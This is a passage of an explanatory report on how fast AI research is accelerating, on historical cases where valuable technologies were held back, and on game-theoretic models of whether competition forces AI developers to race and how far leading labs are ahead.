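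Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in messier work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

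The result also depends partly on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once in early 2026, with no lasting change of pace. An earlier acceleration had other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that on three of four measures, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure shows no acceleration. Reasoning models arrived along with heavier reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer.

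Anthropic employees report far larger productivity gains than the company's overall pace suggests. In informal polls, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, but even if they were accurate for some tasks, the company as a whole would speed up much less. If AI did half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

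The effect seems to be smaller at OpenAI. In the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in its pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. He also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, so automation's share may be growing. Even so, OpenAI's acceleration is weak evidence for an effect as large as the one METR found at Anthropic.

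In tests of original research, AI agents can already do the engineering but struggle with other critical parts of the work. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced entry in the NanoGPT speedrun. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speed gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, though this figure is uncertain. When the company Prime Intellect tested newer models on training research without internet access, none produced a fundamentally new method, though the best were much better than the rest at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results.

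Ramez Naam makes a related objection to forecasts that extend benchmark trends. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites internal data from OpenAI and Google indicating that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks and that models can handle only much shorter pieces of it. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that models completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's benchmark chart predicted.

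AI models can speed up a company's research a lot before they invent anything important, because much of research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a fairly vague instruction and had it carry out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that neither model reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

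Pachocki thinks AI models' weakness at invention could end suddenly. OpenAI gave its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before one model began producing groundbreaking results, and he considers a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027. Progress may come more easily in mathematics, though, because checking a proof takes far less compute than testing a training method on a large model. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

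Developers can change how much they automate research more quickly than any other input. They decide which models their researchers may use, how much compute those models get and which experiments need a person's approval, and they could change any of these within days. Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". Governments have less control for now, because they would need information from inside the companies to know whether a limit on automated research was working.

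### Moore's law and the industry roadmap

People can be in charge of a trend even when it is smooth, though this is often overlooked. Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing, is an example. In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years, and chipmakers kept close to that rate for decades.

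They did so partly by planning. Making a new generation of chips requires new lithography machines, materials, chemicals and testing equipment from different companies, all ready at about the same time. In the early 1990s the American industry association began to publish a roadmap of what each future generation would need and when. By the end of the decade, European, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese partners had joined the effort. The roadmap's tables covered about the next 15 years and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so suppliers could see where to direct their research. Each chipmaker also assumed that its rivals would keep to the schedule and spent heavily to avoid falling behind. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), described such trends as self-fulfilling prophecies, which persist partly because people expect them to and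 invest accordingly.

Expectations could not produce every result the industry wanted. Chipmakers had planned for processor clock speeds to keep rising, as they had for decades, but speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot. Physics limited what was possible, and within those limits the pace of progress depended on investment and coordination.

The pace of AI progress also depends partly on expectations. Past trends lead developers to expect better models and more revenue, so they order chips years ahead, and investors fund them for the same reason. If enough of them came to expect slower progress, they would spend less and progress would probably slow. A steady trend is therefore good evidence of what will happen if people keep behaving as they have, but it is poor evidence that they could not behave differently.

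A slower schedule for AI may be harder to keep than Moore's law was. Chipmakers had a reason to stay in step, because a company gained little from having one machine ready two years before the others it needed. But an AI developer that gets ahead of an agreed schedule can start selling its model immediately.

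## Have valuable technologies been held back before?

If people partly set the pace of a technology, history should include valuable technologies that they chose to delay, limit or give up. Such choices, known as restraint, have been fairly common, though many had little to do with safety.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI governance, surveys valuable technologies that were held back. Maas has counted about 160 candidate cases in his working list and warns that many need much more investigation.

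Some of the delays in the survey were accidents. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Bureaucratic infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme. Early funding for other kinds of AI may have set back neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades.

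In other cases people deliberately stopped developing a technology. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The American physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage.

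Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* treats this limited spread as a counterexample to the common belief that powerful technologies inevitably spread widely.

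Grace made a narrower list of technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have slowed because of concerns about safety or ethics. It includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She infers that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most people think.

AI Impacts later set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which counts a case only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harm to others. By October 2023 the group had investigated three cases, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for them. It valued geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and nuclear power at $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The third case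 was vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts estimated that doing without them during the COVID-19 pandemic led to losses of $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. He urged Berg to stop the experiment, and Mertz dropped it, as Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

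By the summer of 1973 other scientists had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance by similar methods. Worried colleagues wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

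In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the work, issued its guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines specified physical and biological containment for each kind of experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. The middle of its three levels required strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

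The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months, and the strictest rules lasted about two and a half years. The NIH relaxed them in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In July 1981 the NIH exempted work with the standard laboratory strain, which about 80% of studies used, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

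Berg concluded in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that those who had seen no danger in recombinant DNA research were right, since scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. He thought the Asilomar process had worked because the warning came from scientists who wanted to do the research, which won the public's trust, and because they acted before a lasting opposition formed. He doubted it would work for later controversies, which often involved economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreements.

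Economic interests were already present in 1974. According to Yi, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, one of the two inventors named, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory kept working with the clones after learning of the breach, but eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

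The guidelines still influenced what companies did. Genentech built its insulin gene from synthetic DNA partly because Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. The guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA, and Genentech went on to produce insulin.

### Heritable genome editing

Editing the DNA of a human embryo, egg or sperm can produce changes that pass to later generations. This became a practical possibility after 2012, when scientists showed that the bacterial system CRISPR–Cas9 could be used to cut DNA at a chosen place. Such editing might free a family from an inherited disease, but descendants could also inherit any mistake. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared that using such editing to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries already prohibited the practice, and the US Congress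 barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for clinical trials of it. China had guidelines against it but no specific criminal penalty.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. The girls had little need for the edit, because fertility clinics already had a safe way to prevent fathers from passing on the virus. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. A 2020 survey led by the Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly permitted it.

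The norm against creating gene-edited children became stronger after its best-known violation, He Jiankui's project. By late 2025 nobody else had publicly reported the birth of an edited child, though American start-ups had begun raising money for research. Grace finds it notable that so many countries have held back without a formal agreement, since she thinks editing would make them more competitive.

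However, the temptation to edit embryos has been fairly weak. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can test their embryos and choose a healthy one, and a country that edited embryos to gain a competitive advantage would wait decades for the children to grow up. The norm also failed to stop He Jiankui in advance, even though several foreign scientists knew of his plans.

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

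South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its white-minority government began the programme in the 1970s, when it faced growing isolation abroad and Soviet-backed forces in the region, including Cuban troops in Angola. By 1989 it had six bombs and had started on a seventh.

F. W. de Klerk became president that September and soon decided to end the programme. Technicians took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build such weapons and accepting international inspections. De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993. Inspectors compared the remaining uranium with production records and concluded that the programme was over. The decision has held for more than three decades.

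Concern about the technology's dangers seems to have played a small part in South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. Some historians also suspect that he did not want a future black-majority government to inherit the bombs. South Africa had less use for the weapons by then, which made them easier to give up.

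The United States had much less success in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that AI researchers draw from the plan's failure. One is that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A treaty can also appear to work while one of its members secretly breaks it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to write it, signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes founded around 1974. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make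 dangerous microbes resistant to antibiotics, a kind of experiment that Berg had asked scientists to postpone in his letter. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The convention has no inspection system. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

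Meanwhile, others relied on the Soviet promise to obey the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Johnson, the NIH's advisory committee decided in June 1982 that its guidelines did not need to forbid the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons because the convention already did. A ban that nobody can check gives the countries that obey it little reassurance. It also gives others an excuse to cheat, and former Soviet officials later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

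### The halt to strep A vaccine trials

Holding back a technology can also lead to deaths. Group A streptococcus, or strep A, is a bacterium that causes sore throats, deadly infections and rheumatic heart disease. Severe strep A disease kills at least 517,000 people a year, according to *Unveiling the Group A Streptococcus Vaccine-Based L-Rhamnose*. In the 1970s researchers gave volunteers a vaccine made from a purified strep protein, then exposed them to the bacterium. The vaccine was up to 89% effective, with no serious side effects, as Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues report in *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* (2023).

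In 1979 the FDA prohibited strep A organisms and their derivatives in bacterial vaccines. Its advisers had cited a 1960s trial of a cruder vaccine in 21 healthy children whose siblings had had rheumatic fever. Two of the children developed the disease and a third possibly did. But *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* points out that the trial had no control group. *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines* adds that all three children had caught strep A before they fell ill, and strep A itself can cause rheumatic fever.

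The FDA wrote the rule because it was worried about old, poorly defined mixtures that manufacturers sold for colds, asthma and arthritis. In *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005), it explained that it had never meant the rule to cover properly tested new vaccines. But developers had read it that way, and 25 years passed without a reported trial. Grace calls the rule a ban on human trials, which is close to its effect, though not what the FDA intended. The FDA removed the rule in June 2006, when the old mixtures were no longer on the market.

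Nobody knows how many people died because of the rule. The bacterium has many strains and most of its victims live in poorer countries, so a vaccine would have been difficult to develop and sell even without the rule. *The Thousand Faces of Invasive Group A Streptococcal Infections* noted in 2024 that there was still no licensed vaccine. But if the rule delayed a vaccine by ten years, and the vaccine would have prevented one death in ten, the delay would have caused about 500,000 deaths at the present death rate.

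Regulators could have limited the harm by checking whether the rule still made sense. In 1978, the NIH added a procedure for changing its DNA guidelines, and within three years it had exempted most of the work they covered. The strep A rule, by contrast, stayed in force for 27 years.

### Why the record is hard to read

These cases cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a complete list of the technologies people could have built. Maas thinks historians underestimate how often it does. People remember the weapons that states built, while a cancelled proposal may survive only as a footnote or leave no public record. When people do hear of such a proposal, they often assume that it would never have worked and that states would have raced to build it if they had thought it could.

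As Maas acknowledges, people sometimes abandon a project because it looks unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Such cases are weak evidence about whether people can resist a technology that works. Motives can also be hard to establish. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but petrol cars could also travel further and refuel faster. AI Impacts' stricter test excludes many doubtful cases but leaves very few that anyone has investigated properly.

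Secrecy can make restraint look more common than it is. The Soviet Union had officially renounced biological weapons while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other violations may still be unknown. The historical record is enough to show that people don't always build a valuable technology as soon as they can, but not to estimate how likely they are to hold back AI.

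### How AI compares

Maas himself warns against being very optimistic about holding back AI. Past projects were easier to abandon if they took a long time, had uncertain payoffs and offered nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled them or the public was averse to them. He wrote in 2022 that these features "appear absent or less strong for AI", and that AI also lacks many of the features that let countries jointly ban weapons. One of those is easy detection, which mattered a great deal in the nuclear and biological cases. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each condition held.

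| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | South African bombs | Soviet biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profit along the way | At first | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Few owners | One main funder | No | One government | One government |
| Public aversion | Some | Strong | Strong abroad | Strong abroad |
| Easy detection | Partly | No | Yes, with inspections | No |
| Did restraint hold? | Yes, until the NIH relaxed it | Mostly | Yes | No |

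The Soviet programme met three of the four conditions, but restraint still failed because a single owner helps only if that owner wants to stop. South Africa's government wanted to stop once the threats around it receded. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that the main AI powers, by contrast, increasingly associate the technology with survival and military advantage.

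Low profit is the condition AI is least likely to meet, because revenue from each new model helps to pay for the next. In a discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one commenter contrasts AI with nuclear power, estimating that a company can train and deploy a model within a year and break even a few years later. Profitability makes it harder to win political support for limits. Some narrow kinds of AI may still meet the condition. A model designed only to invent pathogens, for example, would have few lawful customers.

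AI is easier to hold back in one respect, at least for now, because a few companies control most of the chips and large data centres. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of Mechanize) adds that fairly few researchers can substantially advance the frontier. Molecular biology also had few such researchers in 1974.

But this concentration protects against a dangerous capability only while that capability takes a lot of compute. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the training time and type of chip stay the same. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about 460 chips after three years and 77 after four. At the threefold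 rate it would still take about 3,700 after three years, while at the sixtyfold rate it would take only 28 after two. Restrictions on research could slow this decline, but they would be much harder to enforce if AI models did the research themselves.

Public aversion is harder to judge. Many people distrust AI, but many of them also use it, whereas the public never used anthrax or atomic bombs. Peter Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI among the changes that would make later restraint politically difficult. But Grace expects that broad public condemnation would influence many separate decisions, from the jobs people accept to the laws governments pass. The norm against heritable editing shows that such norms can work across borders, but it did not have to compete with a product people used every day.

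How easily AI development can be detected depends on its stage. A large training run is easier to find than a secret germ laboratory, but it is harder to tell what the chips are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the infrastructure for dangerous AI has many other uses, so AI may need closer monitoring than other technologies did. Chips in military data centres would be especially hard to monitor because governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors in.

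Detection is much harder after training. Peter Barnett estimates that a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train might run on a few, and the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. South Africa could show inspectors its uranium, and they could check the quantity against its records, but a developer that deleted a dangerous model would have no comparable way to prove that it had not kept a copy.

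## Does competition force developers to hurry?

A developer may want more time for safety work and still hurry, because it expects a rival to use that time to overtake it. In his selection argument, Dafoe describes this pressure among societies over centuries. Game theorists have modeled it among a handful of developers, each acting in its own interest and expecting the others to do the same. In some of their models, competition leads developers to take risks that none of them would take without rivals, while in others even a selfish developer does better by not racing.

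### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the other teams' work then makes no difference. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

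Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, both know these figures, and enmity is 1. Without a rival, the leader would choose complete safety. With one, that choice would give it a score (capability minus safety) of −0.3, and the other team could win with any safety level below 0.8. The other team would do so, because any chance of success is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it. If the leader cut its safety to 0.6, the other team could still win with just under 0.4. Only when the leader's safety falls to 0.2 can the other team do no better than tie, and to tie it would have to abandon all precautions, making a disaster certain if it won. So the leader chooses 0.2, wins, and causes a disaster with probability 0.8.

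The leader's safety in this example equals its lead. With less enmity it can afford more. If the trailing team lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake a leader that is ahead by Δ, it must accept a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is also the most it can expect to gain. Overtaking therefore stops being worthwhile when

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.6. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

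To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let chance decide each team's capability, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
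| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When all capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is a third of μ with two teams but only a sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. Extra teams don't raise the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

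More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A leader that can see a rival just behind it knows it has to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing can only weigh the average benefit of cutting corners against the danger. If μ is 2, two teams with maximum enmity face no risk if neither knows any capabilities, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both capabilities are public. With lower enmity, though, making capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, as the table shows.

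The model only covers information about capability, so its result is not a general argument against openness. A team that could see its rival taking precautions would have less reason to fear being overtaken by a reckless one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Real developers fall between the model's public and private cases. Test scores show how capable an AI system is within days of its release, but companies disclose little about the systems they are still training.

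The risk of 0.8 depends on an arbitrary scale and on the assumption that each increase in safety slows development by the same amount, so it is not a forecast. Some safety work also makes an AI system more useful to customers, so it may slow development little or not at all. The assumption of maximum enmity is also extreme. Few executives are likely to consider a competitor's safe and successful product as bad as a catastrophe, though some officials might feel that way about a rival country's. The model also has a finish line, which commercial AI has not had so far.

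### When racing is the worse choice

Unlike the teams in this model, the players in Grace's games can hold back. In her version of an ordinary arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons and takes ten units from the other player if it ends up with more weapons. Building gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. In a second version, everything is destroyed if anyone builds, and each player loses ten units. In a third, the chance of destruction is 50%. Each pair of numbers below gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

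| Choices | Arms race | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first builds | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

If building is certain to cause destruction, it is always a mistake, so having a rival is no reason to race. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the other. A player who expects the rival to build loses 6 by building and 10 by holding back, while a player who expects the rival to hold back does best by holding back too. Both players building and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

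With Grace's payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never above 90%. Between those levels, each player does best by copying the other. But she chose the numbers for illustration and notes that human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the research budget. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone would be the better choice only up to a risk of about 8%. Matching a rival who was already building would still be better up to 90%, because the game treats the danger as the same whether one player builds or both do. If a second project added an equal and independent risk, matching the rival would be better only up to about 9%. The case for joining a race therefore depends heavily on whether the second project adds to the danger.

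Grace also tried a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and some of each player's safety work helps the other. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. The opponent puts everything into speed and is a little less trustworthy than the player, with a 5% chance of spoiling an otherwise excellent outcome. A player who also races has a 50% chance of coming first, while one who works only on safety has none. If half the value of the player's safety work reaches the opponent, the player does best to work only on safety, though many people would race in that position. A rough calculation from these figures gives about an 88% chance of a good outcome from working only on safety, against 84% from racing.

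If the opponent ignored the safety work completely, racing would be slightly better. Grace acknowledges that the models are flawed and sensitive to their assumptions. She uses them to argue that it isn't obvious whether a developer in a race should speed up, which a few plausible counterexamples are enough to show. These counterexamples matter most for a developer that could publish useful safety methods, and least for one whose rivals wouldn't adopt them.

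### What would make developers cooperate?

Grace's middle case has a good outcome and a bad one. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the conditions that help players reach the good one. Cooperation here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social impact, so companies can cooperate and still compete over everything else.

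Askell and colleagues assume that a company will cooperate if it expects to do better that way, given its belief about the other company:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here *p* is the probability that the other company will be careful. The first company's payoff is *a* if both companies are careful, *b* if only the first company is, *c* if only the other is, and *d* if neither is.

Suppose each company's payoff is 4 if both are careful (*a*), 0 if it alone is careful (*b*), 5 if it alone hurries (*c*) and 2 if both hurry (*d*). Both companies would prefer that both be careful than that both hurry, but each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so trusting its rival to be careful would not change its choice. Now suppose customers start to avoid companies that cut corners when a careful rival is available, which lowers *c* to 3. A company then does better by being careful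 if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. If the loss from being the only careful company also shrank, raising *b* to 1, that threshold would fall to one-half.

Laws can do more than customers in this example, because they can change what happens when everybody hurries. If *b* were still 0 and every hasty company paid a penalty of 2, *c* would fall to 3 and *d* to 0. A company would then do better by being careful if it saw any chance that its rival would be careful too. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is probably because regulators, courts and customers punish them for failures. These pressures looked weaker for AI companies in 2019, partly because customers could not tell how safe a model was and much of the harm could fall on other people.

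The analysis lists five things that encourage cooperation: more trust, bigger gains when every company is careful, smaller losses for a company that is careful when others aren't, smaller gains from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome when nobody is careful. These factors affect one another. A company that shows what it is doing gives others a reason to trust it, and each sign of bad faith makes the next agreement harder to reach. Repeated dealings also help, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But if one sudden advance could put a company permanently ahead, its rivals might never get the chance to retaliate.

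Cooperation is harder when competitors are close, because a small amount of cheating could change who leads. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Keeping that promise would reduce the number of competing teams, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. Askell and colleagues also list complications that their equation leaves out. Companies may differ in how careful they are, neglect safety unintentionally, or disagree about whether somebody has broken a promise.

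The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have studied promises of this kind with evolutionary game theory. They simulate a population of developers, each following a strategy such as always taking precautions or always skipping them. A developer that skips precautions moves faster but may lose everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most, and the researchers look at which strategies are common in the long run.

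In a 2020 paper, Han and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on the length of the race. If developers can win quickly, those who ignore safety tend to come out ahead, at society's expense when the risks are high. In longer races, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, so punishing every risky developer can do harm. In a 2022 paper, they let developers choose whether to join a safety pledge and had either peers or an institution punish those who joined and then broke it. This gave socially beneficial results in all the short-race scenarios they considered, while leaving developers outside the pledge free to experiment.

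That result is encouraging for voluntary pledges, but the pledges in the model carry penalties. Without them, a company could sign a pledge, attract cautious customers and still move faster by quietly skipping the tests. The simulations also assume that developers can learn from failures as strategies spread and die out. If a single failure could be catastrophic for everyone, there would be no time for better strategies to spread.

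### How far ahead are the leaders?

In the race models, a lead gives a developer room to be careful. Real leads are easiest to measure between closed and open-weight models. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this gap is also a rough guide to the American lead over China.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He counts from when a publicly available closed model reached a given score on a fixed index of tests to when a developer published the parameters of an open-weight model with the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his analysis, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out. On 3 December 2026 it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a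 better open-weight model, so two accurate measurements a month apart can differ a lot. The lag at release also varied among earlier models, from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, an American model.

Other researchers find larger gaps. Epoch AI put the average gap between January and May 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October it found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability (*Open-weight models*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that one of those models, GLM-5.2, was closer to the frontier in hacking than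 in general ability, the opposite of Epoch AI's pattern. Its general ability was similar to that of an American model from December 2025, while its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026.

The choice of tests accounts for part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may prepare their models for well-known tests, deliberately or not. In July 2026, Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, and suggested that its benchmark results overstated its abilities.

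It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's general estimate of the gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four the following spring.

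All these figures compare models that the public can use. American developers keep stronger models for internal use, sometimes for months, so their true lead is probably longer. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know little about them.

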